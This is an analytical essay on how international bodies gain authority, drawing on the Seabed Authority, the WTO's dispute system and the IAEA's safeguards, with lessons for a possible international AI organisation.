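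In real bodies too, the members' share of the regulated activity can be much larger than their share of the world's countries. The GATT began in 1947 with 23 members, which were about 60 percent of the world's market economies but had a much larger share of world trade (Gilligan 2004, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*). The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals it restricted.

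Treaty drafters have used both measures for decades. The main convention on pollution from ships could take effect only after ratification by 15 states whose merchant fleets made up at least half of the world's tonnage. The Paris Agreement on climate change required 55 parties with 55 percent of emissions. A country's weight under such rules depends on what the drafters count. Liberia and Panama rank very high by tonnage because so many foreign shipowners register there, but they account for little of the cargo shipped or received.

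### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has had wide membership from the start, but the United States has never joined. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and a company needs a contract with the ISA to explore or mine it. The ISA has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

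Voting rules probably did less to keep the United States out of the ISA than Forethought suggests. Forethought tentatively attributes the American absence to developing countries' refusal to accept weighted voting. The United States rejected the seabed part of the convention in 1982, and in 1994 other governments agreed to rewrite it, largely to meet American objections. The new terms promised the United States a permanent place on the ISA's Council if it joined. They also divided the Council into four chambers, including one for the largest consumers of the minerals and one for the largest investors, and let a majority in any chamber block an important decision. The Clinton administration signed the agreement, but the Senate has never consented to ratification.

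For thirty years the American absence made little practical difference, because nobody was ready to mine. Then in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries had explored under ISA contracts, applied for an American permit. In November 2026 it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

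Other companies followed. The news site Mongabay mapped the applications in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico rich in metal-bearing nodules. It found that companies had sought or received American rights to an area about half the size of what the international community had designated for mining (*US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Now Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, The Maritime Executive, 2026). If the two areas don't overlap, American claims cover about a third of their combined area. Most of the applications came within a year and a half. The ISA's coverage therefore fell sharply while its membership hardly changed.

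Some of the American claims overlap with areas that the ISA has already contracted to other companies or reserved for developing countries. Commercial mining has not begun anywhere, so it is uncertain whose title will be recognised by buyers and banks.

The same events also partly support the view that outputs create authority. The ISA has never finished the rules that companies need before they can mine commercially. Its Council postponed them again in July 2026, as Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*, and more than 40 governments oppose mining until scientists know more about the damage. The delay gave companies a reason to leave, but they could act on it only because a powerful state outside the ISA was willing to license them.

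The United States may still have duties on the seabed under customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that this law requires the country to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining starts, partly on the evidence of its own past practice. The argument may well be sound, but it is hard to see which court could make the United States comply. The port and market restrictions that Wang proposes would have much more force against a mining company that needed a smelter in Japan or customers in Europe than against one that could land, process and sell everything in the United States.

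### Whether more members mean weaker rules

The ISA had reason not to offer the United States whatever it wanted, because terms that attract a reluctant state can weaken the rules for everyone else. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth (how many states take part) and depth (how much the rules require of them).

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) gives the best-known version of the argument. In a simple version of its example, eleven states around a polluted sea vote on a single pollution limit for everyone. They are ranked from the state that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven vote by simple majority, the limit is the one the sixth state prefers, because that state is in the middle. If the first five make an agreement without the others, the third state is in the middle and the limit is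 much stricter. The paper assumes a two-thirds majority, but the logic is the same. It recommends starting with committed states and admitting others as they become more willing.

Consensus makes the effect stronger. Suppose that ten states prefer strictness levels from 1 to 10, and that everyone must accept the same level. All ten together agree on 1, because the least strict state blocks anything higher. The three strictest states, which prefer 8, 9 and 10, agree on 8. Whether the small group achieves more depends on how much of the activity it covers. If members do exactly what they agreed and outsiders do nothing, then

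total effect = agreed strictness × coverage.

When each state has a tenth of the activity, the ten-state agreement scores 1 × 100 percent = 1.0 and the three-state agreement scores 8 × 30 percent = 2.4, so the smaller group does better. The five strictest states would do better still, because they would agree on 6 and cover half the activity, for a score of 3.0.

Now suppose the three strictest states together have only 5 percent of the activity. Their agreement scores 8 × 5 percent = 0.4, less than half the score of the weak agreement among all ten. The three would need 12.5 percent of the activity to match it. A group that starts with 30 percent could fall below that level if its strict rules drove enough business abroad.

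Gilligan replies that the trade-off disappears if members need not all accept the same level. Two states that care about a polluted sea do not have to pollute more to bring in a third that cares less. The third state wants a generous limit for itself, and it gains nothing if the others also get one. In the ten-state example, each state could accept the level it prefers. The table shows the results, assuming in the last column that the other seven states divide the remaining 95 percent equally.

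| Agreement | Equal shares of the activity | Strictest three have 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All ten states, one level (1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strictest three states, one level (8) | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| All ten states, each at its preferred level | 5.5 | 4.25 |

Gilligan's own model goes further, because its states bargain over their limits. Without a treaty, four states each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth emits 2, for a total of 6. Each state would like the others to emit nothing. If the first four make a treaty without the fifth, the total falls to 3.47. If all five join and accept different limits, it falls to 2.18. The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, from 2 to 1.34, but in return three of the others emit 0.11 each instead of the 0.33 they would emit under the four-state treaty. The state that proposes the treaty gets an easier limit of about 0.5 in both cases.

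The model has a weakness that matters for bodies like the ISA. The fifth state would be even better off if the other four went ahead without it, since it would benefit from their cuts without making any. Gilligan rules this out by assuming the treaty fails unless every invited state accepts, but acknowledges that real treaties do not usually work this way. A state that expects the others to go ahead regardless has much less reason to join, however generous the terms.

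Some rules also have to be the same for everyone. Countries with a common currency share one money supply. When the European Community adopted a common tariff on imports, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. Gilligan adds that some agreements exist to set a common rule, which is valuable because others use it too. A shipping container standard, for example, would be useless if each port could choose its own size. The trade-off is therefore most likely where network effects make having many followers most valuable.

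Negotiating different terms for different states also takes more work. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a multilateral agreement offers every state the same deal, regardless of that state's compliance costs. Separate bilateral deals can fit each state better, but governments have to negotiate many of them.

Research since Gilligan suggests that the trade-off exists in some settings but not others. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it holds for the first trade agreement among a large group of states, because they want different things, but not for follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object to the simple version of the trade-off because depth has several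 dimensions, and an agreement can be deep in one respect without deterring states from joining.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, apply the trade-off to AI. They expect that a central AI organisation would have to either restrict its membership to have strong rules or weaken its rules to attract wide membership. One of their examples is the Paris Agreement. Its negotiators removed most of the legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States has since left twice.

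The Paris Agreement also shows a limit to Gilligan's reply. Countries have different targets under the agreement, as Gilligan would recommend, but each chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In Gilligan's model, by contrast, a state gets an easier limit only by giving up something the others want.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that agreement takes longer with more parties. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs under the GATT. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to produce a 38 percent cut among 125 parties. The number of parties surely slowed the later talks, but those talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of adding parties.

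The dilemma that Cihon and colleagues describe applies to an AI organisation that sets one standard for all its members. It is less serious for one that requires more of the few countries where companies develop the most capable models than of the many that only use them. Those few countries would still have to accept the heavier obligations, and they may prefer not to join.

### Votes, vetoes and ways out

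Founders who want powerful and weak states in the same body have to reassure both. Powerful states fear that a majority of small ones will outvote them, and weak states fear that the powerful ones will control it.

Weighted voting deals with the first fear. At the IMF, a country's votes depend mainly on the size of its economy. Changes to the IMF's charter need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States has about 16 percent, so it is the only country that can block a change alone. Forethought describes a more complicated arrangement at Intelsat, which governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States could have built a network by itself but wanted the good publicity of an international one. An important decision at first needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days the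 requirement fell to 8.5 percent, and the United States no longer needed European votes.

Weak states have less reason to join such a body unless they get something in return. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, argue that founders offer them vetoes or exit clauses. With a veto, a small state can block a decision that would harm it, or demand a concession for letting the decision pass. With an exit clause, its threat to leave is more believable. When governments designed the IMF in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department argued that large countries would use their votes with more restraint if they knew that small ones could withdraw.

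The treaties that Daßler and colleagues examined fit this account. Exit clauses appear in 41 percent of founding treaties that require unanimity, where every state already has a veto, compared with 57 percent of those that give each state one vote and decide by majority, and 77 percent of those that weight votes. Both kinds of safeguard were also more common when the founders were more unequal in power.

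The adviser probably overestimated how much the threat to leave helps a small state. The threat works only if the other members would be worse off without the state that makes it, and a poor country that left the IMF would lose access to loans while the IMF carried on much as before. The threat works better for powerful states. Daßler and colleagues accept that declining powers increasingly use vetoes and exit clauses to extract concessions, and suggest special penalties for powerful members that leave. It is not clear why such a state would agree to these penalties or pay them. Omitting the exit clause does not stop powerful states from leaving either. The constitution of the World Health Organization has none, and the United States left in January 2026 under a right that Congress had reserved when the country joined.

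### Which states a body cannot do without

The number of members matters in itself only in a few situations. One is when any single country can serve as a refuge, as with hidden bank accounts. Another is when a body's main purpose is to speak for everyone, although governments can praise such a body and still ignore it. Otherwise, the share of the relevant activity that members account for is a better guide to a body's authority. The Basel Committee, the Financial Action Task Force and the early Montreal Protocol all had few members, but those members accounted for a large share of the activity being governed.

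But coverage measures where an activity takes place now, and companies can move. In 2024 American membership would have added little to the ISA's coverage, because the United States had licensed hardly any seabed exploration itself. Its absence later mattered because it had a law under which companies could apply for licences, a large market for the metals, and enough power to ignore complaints. Founders therefore need to know which states could host an activity if others restricted it, and which states control something the activity needs, such as ports, banks or buyers.

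For many activities there may be only a handful of such states, and recruiting a hundred others will not make up for a missing one. Because the essential states know how much the body needs them, they can refuse to join until they get a veto, and then use it to keep the rules weak.

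## The WTO as a model for an AI organisation

From 1995 to 2019 the World Trade Organization partly solved the problem of essential states that insist on a veto. The United States, the European Union and Japan belonged from the start and China joined in 2001, yet none of them could block a ruling against itself. Anyone who wants international AI rules that bind powerful countries has reason to study how this worked. The arrangement broke down because the founders had left a veto in another part of the system.

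### How a complaint becomes a ruling

Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, governments could take complaints to panels of experts. But a panel's report took effect only if every member, including the government that had lost, agreed to adopt it. The treaty that created the WTO reversed this rule.

A dispute now starts when one government formally requests consultations with another. If they have not settled within 60 days, the complainant can request a panel at the Dispute Settlement Body, a regular meeting of all WTO members. The respondent can refuse the first request. If the complainant asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the complainant, opposes it. Brazil made its first request on 24 November 2026, over American duties of 25 percent on most Brazilian products and a further 12.5 percent that the United States tied to forced labour. The United States objected,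 according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), but it cannot stop the panel if Brazil makes a second request.

A panel usually consists of three trade lawyers, academics or officials, who hear both sides and report on whether the measure breaks WTO rules. Until 2019 either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose seven judges served four-year terms and heard each case in groups of three. The Dispute Settlement Body adopts the final report unless every member objects. Since the winning side is unlikely to object, adoption is practically automatic.

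The losing government gets a reasonable period to comply, usually up to 15 months. If it does nothing, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, normally by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. Again, only a unanimous objection can block the request. Arbitrators cap the retaliation at the amount of trade the winner is losing, so a country that loses $100 million a year in exports can block about $100 million a year of imports. The WTO collects no fines, and the remedy normally covers only future damage.

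In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union had already listed American goods, including Florida oranges, on which it would raise tariffs in response, and Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December. The threat of these tariffs probably mattered more to the White House than the legal reasoning, but without the ruling, the European retaliation would itself have been open to challenge.

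Small countries have less power to threaten retaliation. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its restrictions.

Governments still used the system heavily. By mid-2020 they had brought about 600 disputes in 25 years, while the International Court of Justice had received fewer than 180 cases since 1947. More than half of WTO disputes ended without a panel. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) cites research in which earlier rulings made early settlement more likely in later disputes, because both sides could predict the result better. Rulings therefore also helped governments that had no part in the case. This is good evidence that outputs add to a body's authority, but the WTO's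 members had agreed to be bound by rulings before its judges issued any.

### Appeals into the void

The founders reversed the consensus rule for adopting rulings but kept the ordinary one for appointing judges, so a single objection could stop an appointment. American governments had long complained that the Appellate Body was inventing obligations. They particularly disliked its rulings against anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs a country puts on goods that foreign companies sell there for less than they charge at home. In 2016 the Obama administration refused one judge a second term, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case, and the Biden administration continued to block appointments.

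By November 2026, 132 members had joined a proposal to start filling the vacancies. The United States blocked it for the 102nd time, and recalled that it had identified 56 examples of the judges exceeding their powers between 2000 and 2019. The complaint has some merit, because the negotiators had deliberately left parts of the anti-dumping rules vague and the judges had to decide what they meant. But it only partly explains American disaffection. Parizek, Weinhardt and Srivastava (2025), in *Revitalising and Reforming the World Trade Organization in an Age of Geopolitics*, report that many people trace that disaffection to the WTO's failure to restrain Chinese industrial policy, which better appeal rulings would not have fixed. In April 2026 the United States doubted that even a reformed dispute system would be viable, according to the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group.

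Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore halt the case by appealing to a court with no judges. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". Indonesia did it after the European Union won a case against its restrictions on raw materials. The United States did it in February 2026, after losing to China over tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. That month, it also blocked the appointment of judges for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

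The European Union, which campaigns to restore the court, has done the same. In November 2025 it appealed against a ruling in Indonesia's favour on stainless steel. In EU (2026) statements to the Dispute Settlement Body, its representative said the panel had made serious legal errors and Indonesia had turned down offers of another way to appeal. That is a fair answer, but Indonesia's steel exporters still had no ruling they could enforce.

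The alternative was the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which the EU, China, Brazil, Canada and others set up in 2020. WTO rules let two governments agree to arbitration, and MPIA members promise in advance to use it for appeals against one another and to accept the result. A random draw from a standing pool of ten arbitrators decides who hears each case. In September 2026 Cambodia's entry brought the MPIA to 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU and its 27 member states account for 28 of the 62.

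The trade figure flatters the arrangement, because an appeal needs two members. If the members account for 60 percent of world trade and trade with everyone in proportion, then only

0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent

of world trade takes place between two of them. The United States, India and Indonesia remain outside. Comerma counted 165 complaints against the United States up to September 2025, about a quarter of all those that governments had ever filed.

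The MPIA has also produced few rulings. Its first, in December 2022, concerned Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. In February 2026 the EU welcomed Colombia's efforts to comply but said the matter was still unresolved. Even so, the MPIA shows that a willing group can rebuild a lost function without asking the state that destroyed it, as long as the group's main need is not to control that state's conduct.

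### Fewer complaints

WTO members filed 593 complaints from 1995 to 2019, or about 24 a year, and 51 from 2020 to 2025, or 8.5 a year. The decline looks steeper when measured from 2018, when members filed 38 complaints, the most since 1998, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Single years are a poor guide to the trend, since members filed only eight complaints in 2011, when the Appellate Body was working normally. But no earlier six-year period averaged fewer than about 15 complaints a year.

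Bown and Mavroidis (2024) argue in *Things Have Changed* that the possibility of an appeal into the void must have discouraged governments from filing complaints. They say 2022 had the fewest disputes, but the WTO lists eight for that year and five for 2020, when the pandemic may also have played a part. Their explanation is plausible, because a government has less reason to spend money and lose goodwill over a case if the other side can block the result.

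Complaints then rose from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Six of the 13 concerned the Trump administration's tariffs, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026), a post on a trade law blog. The governments that filed those six knew that the United States could void any ruling. They may have wanted a finding to show their own voters, or a stronger position in talks. China and Türkiye have used a panel report this way in talks over Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles. The panel issued its report in July 2026, and the two governments have repeatedly asked other members to postpone adopting it while they negotiate.

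### 166 members and the consensus rule

The WTO lost its ability to make new rules before its court failed, and the United States was not the only cause. The last great round of trade talks, the Uruguay Round, ended in 1994 with more than 120 governments agreeing to the whole package by consensus. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) explains that consensus worked because the United States and the European Community could make refusal very damaging. They planned to leave the old GATT and join the new WTO, after which they would owe their earlier tariff promises only to countries that accepted the whole package. Most governments could not do without access to both markets, so they signed.

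The next round began in Doha in 2001 on the same all-or-nothing principle. Members blocked it at Cancún in 2003, and at Nairobi in 2015 they openly stated that they no longer agreed on whether to continue. Meanwhile, membership rose from the GATT's 128 to 166. The main disputes were between large members, old and new, so the number of newcomers alone did not wreck the talks. But each accession added a possible veto without adding a way to overcome it.

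India has used its veto the most visibly. It accounts for about 2 percent of world trade, according to Parizek and colleagues. In 2013 ministers agreed on the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures. India blocked the agreement in July 2014, demanding better terms on public food stocks, and the other members gave way that November.

The Trade Facilitation Agreement is one of the few successes since 1995. It lets each developing country decide when to take on many of the obligations, much as Gilligan recommends for bringing reluctant states into an agreement. Members also agreed in 2022 to ban some fisheries subsidies, including those for illegal fishing, and that agreement took effect in September 2025. They are still negotiating the harder issue of subsidies that encourage overfishing in general.

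Since 2017, smaller groups of members have negotiated among themselves on subjects such as investment and electronic commerce. Some of the resulting agreements need every WTO member's consent to become part of WTO law, and India has obstructed them. The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, nevertheless accepted the formal deposit of the electronic commerce agreement. At a meeting in October 2026, the United States criticised her for it and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The African, Caribbean and Pacific group opposes these small-group deals, but two-thirds of its members take part in the one on investment, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out.

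The Third World Network described the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 as a failure. The reform talks continued in Geneva, where four ambassadors now lead discussions on decision-making, basic principles, development and fair competition. According to a WTO (2026) summary of the October session, members welcomed progress but were still discussing how to organise the talks. Peter Ungphakorn, in Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026), thought that the claims of progress rested mainly on the number of papers and meetings, and that members were "keeping the discussion alive (or treading water)".

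Okonjo-Iweala's assessment was closer to Ungphakorn's. On 30 November she told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Members have missed such targets before. In June 2022 ministers aimed to have a fully working dispute system by 2024, according to the *Dispute settlement* chapter of the WTO's annual report.

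Existing rules have lasted better. Robert Wolfe, a Canadian trade scholar, argues in Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (2026) that people notice violations and overlook everyday compliance. Members submitted 6,468 notices of new or changed trade measures in 2025. The WTO secretariat estimates that 72 percent of goods trade still takes place on most-favoured-nation terms, under which a country charges all its WTO partners the same tariff. Parizek and colleagues reported a staff estimate of around 80 percent in early 2025. If the two figures are comparable, the share of trade covered by this basic rule fell by about a tenth in under two years without any member leaving.

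Even so, 72 percent is a lot for an organisation that has no appeals court and whose members cannot agree on new rules. Habit probably explains some of it. Customs offices already have the tariffs in their computers, and charging everyone the same is simple. Rules that governments have built into their own administration can keep working for years after the international body has lost the power to enforce them.

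### Whether joining raises trade

If membership itself were valuable, countries that joined the GATT or the WTO should trade more than similar countries that did not. Economists test this with the gravity model, in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them:

log(trade) = a + b × log(size₁ × size₂) − c × log(distance) + d × (both are members) + other factors.

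The last named term equals 1 if both countries are members and 0 otherwise. Membership multiplies trade by eᵈ, so d = 0 means no effect and d = 1 means trade is about 2.7 times what it would have been.

Andrew Rose applied this model to 175 countries over about fifty years in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004). In the main version d was close to zero, but it rose to about 0.15, or roughly 16 percent more trade, when Rose also controlled for lasting features of each country. The low tariffs that rich countries offer to poor ones appeared to double trade, so the method could detect a trade policy that worked.

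Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz (2007) objected that Rose had counted colonies, newly independent states and provisional members as outsiders, though many of them had GATT rights and duties without formal membership. This made the difference in trade between members and outsiders look too small. When the three researchers counted everyone with those rights and duties as participants, they found that participation had raised trade substantially.

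Arvind Subramanian and Shang-Jin Wei (2007) thought the average hid large differences between countries and products. They estimated that the GATT and the WTO had raised world trade by about 120 percent, or about $8 trillion in 2000 alone. Nearly all the gain went to rich countries, which had cut their tariffs. Poorer members, of which the GATT had required little, gained little. Trade also did not grow in products that governments kept protecting.

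Later studies reached conflicting results. Theo Eicher and Christian Henn (2011) controlled for the lasting ties between each pair of countries and for each regional trade agreement, and the WTO effect disappeared. Mario Larch and colleagues (2019) then added the goods that each country sells domestically. They reasoned that a country that cuts tariffs for everyone will trade more with both members and non-members, so comparing the two groups misses most of the gain. They estimated that membership raised trade between members by 171 percent and trade between members and non-members by 88 percent. They published these results as a WTO staff paper, which is a reason for some caution, but their point about comparisons is sound.

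The estimates range from zero to 171 percent, depending mostly on which countries the researchers compare. Subramanian and Wei's result is the most useful for founders of other organisations, because it suggests that members gained from the commitments they carried out and that countries that joined without changing anything gained little. The 88 percent figure is less encouraging for founders, because if outsiders receive much of the benefit anyway, that benefit gives them little reason to join.

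### What an AI organisation could borrow

An AI organisation could copy the WTO's binding dispute settlement, so that one government could bring a case against another for failing to control a dangerous AI developer. It could also make access to its members' markets depend on compliance, or let governments exchange concessions on AI for concessions on other issues. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, warns that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing bodies and rules, and American policy has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements, so the United States might not sign the WTO treaty today.

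*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) develops the idea of conditional market access. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI, and a new International AI Organization would certify countries that adopted and enforced them. National regulators would license and monitor companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so that each new member would raise the economic cost of staying out.

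The plan names civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force as its models, but its penalty, loss of market access, is also the WTO's. In both cases, the penalty's force depends on how much of a country's exports the participating countries buy. Suppose a country's companies earn $10 billion a year from exports that involve AI, and proper oversight would cost the country $4 billion. If certified countries buy 60 percent of those exports, exclusion costs up to $6 billion and the country has reason to comply. If they buy 30 percent, exclusion costs at most $3 billion, which is less than the cost of oversight, so the country has no such reason.

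By that reasoning, the plan would work best on medium-sized exporting countries. It would work less well on the United States and China, which have large home markets and whose AI companies most need oversight. If either stayed out, every certified country would have to ban a wide range of its goods and accept retaliation, which few would do. The banned goods would also be hard to define. When companies use AI for design, accounting and logistics, it plays a part in almost every supply chain, so the ban would either cover nearly all trade or need a much narrower definition. A developer could also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone could download them without going through customs.

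Trading concessions across issues has worked better, up to a point. In the Uruguay Round, developing countries accepted stronger rules on patents and copyright partly in return for promises on textiles and farm goods. An AI agreement could offer chips, computing power or technical help to countries that accept oversight. But linking issues also lets a government hold up one agreement to gain something in another, as India did when it held up an agreement on customs procedures to seek concessions on food stocks. Linking issues helped when two powers could impose the whole package, but in an AI negotiation the United States and China would first have to want the same one.

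### How AI hazards differ from tariffs

A tariff is hard to hide, because the importer gets a bill for it. Subsidies are harder to see, and the WTO has done much worse with them. Parizek and colleagues report that it has been unable to make China disclose its industrial support properly. AI hazards would often be even harder to see. A customer who buys an AI service from abroad cannot tell whether the developer skipped a safety test, and the developer may not know what the model can do. In the WTO model's defence, most of the organisation's daily work is notification and discussion in committees, and a similar duty to report AI rules and incidents seems useful even without a court. This depends on governments actually reporting, though, and they are least likely to report what they want to hide.

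The WTO also relies on injured governments to bring cases. According to research Comerma describes, they usually do so when the affected industry is concentrated enough to organise, and when the government has lawyers and can threaten to retaliate. If a measure hurts many countries a little, each has reason to wait for another to pay for the case. The harm from a fraud tool or a faulty AI model could easily be spread this way, over dozens of countries that have few trade lawyers. WTO law partly addresses this problem, because a complainant does not generally have to prove that it lost any trade. An AI treaty could likewise allow complaints about a missing test before anyone was hurt, though somebody would still have to find out that the test was missing.

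Retaliation in trade is also fairly easy to measure and undo. Arbitrators estimate the lost exports, the winner blocks a similar amount of trade, and both sides can lift their barriers afterwards. Arbitrators would struggle to put a figure on an AI risk. If one side's experts put the chance of $500 billion in damage at 1 percent and the other side's put it at 0.01 percent, the expected loss is $5 billion by the first estimate and $50 million by the second. If the damage did occur, a remedy that covered only the future would come too late, because a government cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have copied.

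WTO rules bind governments, but private companies develop most advanced AI. Trade law already addresses private conduct in its rules on dumping, which is when companies sell goods abroad at low prices. The WTO does not forbid companies to do this, but it lets the importing country charge an extra duty if it can show that the dumping harms its own industry. An AI treaty could similarly allow a country to shut out a company's products after a finding that they were unsafe. This would protect the importing country's customers but do little about a model that endangered people outside the markets where the company sold it.

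The delays would matter more for AI. Bush's steel tariffs stayed in place for 21 months, even though the case moved quickly and the WTO's appeals court was still working. China complained about the American tax credits in March 2024, and nearly two years later the United States appealed the ruling to that court, which can no longer hear cases. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Urgent procedures could help, and WTO rules already shorten some deadlines for perishable goods, but a panel would still need months to collect evidence that only the respondent or its companies held.

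National security may be the greatest obstacle. Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, in circumstances such as war or another emergency in international relations. Parizek and colleagues write that the WTO has no authority to judge which interests a government may treat as security interests. Panels have, however, claimed a limited power to review how governments use the exception. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that such questions were not for the WTO to decide, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear cases.

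The dispute reached AI in December 2022, when China complained to the WTO about American export controls on advanced chips and the United States defended the controls on security grounds. Trager and colleagues try to avoid the problem by limiting their plan to civilian AI. But the same model can write business software and help to plan a cyberattack, so a government could keep outsiders from examining a company by describing the company's work as military.

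### Using trade to enforce other bodies' standards

Defenders of the WTO model can reasonably answer many of these objections by saying that trade officials do not need to understand AI. A specialist body could set the standards, and trade measures could enforce them. Food safety already works somewhat like this. The WTO sets no limits on pesticides or drugs in food, but under its rules since 1995, a country is presumed to comply if it follows the standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. A country with stricter limits has to justify them scientifically.

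Governments had been free to ignore Codex standards, and the link to trade law made the standards far more important and more political. In 2012, for example, the commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The Codex case is strong evidence that a technical body's outputs gain authority when another institution attaches consequences to them.

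However, the link with Codex mainly restrains importing countries that regulate too much. It does not require exporting countries to make their food safe. An AI standard with the same legal status would protect a country that banned products falling below it. But it would also expose a country with stricter rules to complaints, which governments that want higher AI safety standards might regret.

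A US ban on shrimp imports in the 1990s is a closer precedent for what Trager and colleagues propose. It applied to countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. The United States then began to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. WTO law can therefore allow an import ban that depends on how another country regulates its industry, provided the ban treats countries even-handedly.

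The WTO also granted a waiver in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose members trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. That waiver needed broad agreement among governments, and a similar one for AI would be hard to get while any member could object.

Newer cases are less settled. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. Russia requested a panel on the charge in July 2026, and the EU objected that the measure was even-handed and served the climate (EU, 2026). The American duty on Brazilian goods over forced labour also uses trade to enforce a standard, but the United States itself decided that Brazil had fallen short. Brazil has reason to suspect ordinary protectionism, and without an appeals court the question may never be finally settled. A ban on goods from countries with weak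 AI oversight would raise the same suspicion unless someone other than the country imposing it had found the oversight to be weak.

An AI organisation could leave penalties to customs officers and trade ministries, but it would still have to tell them which countries were meeting the standard. American officials could judge a shrimp programme by visiting harbours and looking at nets, but checking compliance for AI would require access to data centres and company records, which inspectors are more likely to get than governments that sue one another.

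## How the IAEA's inspections came to carry weight

The International Atomic Energy Agency has been sending inspectors into sensitive buildings for more than sixty years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a similar agency for AI, partly because of this record. The inspectors mainly report on whether a country can account for its nuclear material, and exporters mostly trust their findings. Australia and Canada sell uranium only to countries that accept IAEA inspections, and they do not normally send their own inspectors.

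### From declaration to conclusion

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and they begin with a declaration. A government lists the nuclear material in the country, describes the plants that hold it, and then reports every change, such as fuel arriving from abroad or spent fuel leaving a reactor. The IAEA keeps a running account of the material in each part of each plant. About once a year, the operator takes inventory and inspectors check the figures. They count fuel assemblies, weigh cylinders of uranium, use radiation detectors to confirm that the contents match the label, and send samples to a laboratory outside Vienna.

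Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't stop them from doing so. A camera above a pond of spent fuel records anything that a crane lifts out. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing odd, inspectors can rely on their last measurement. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if it loses the record, it has to measure again.

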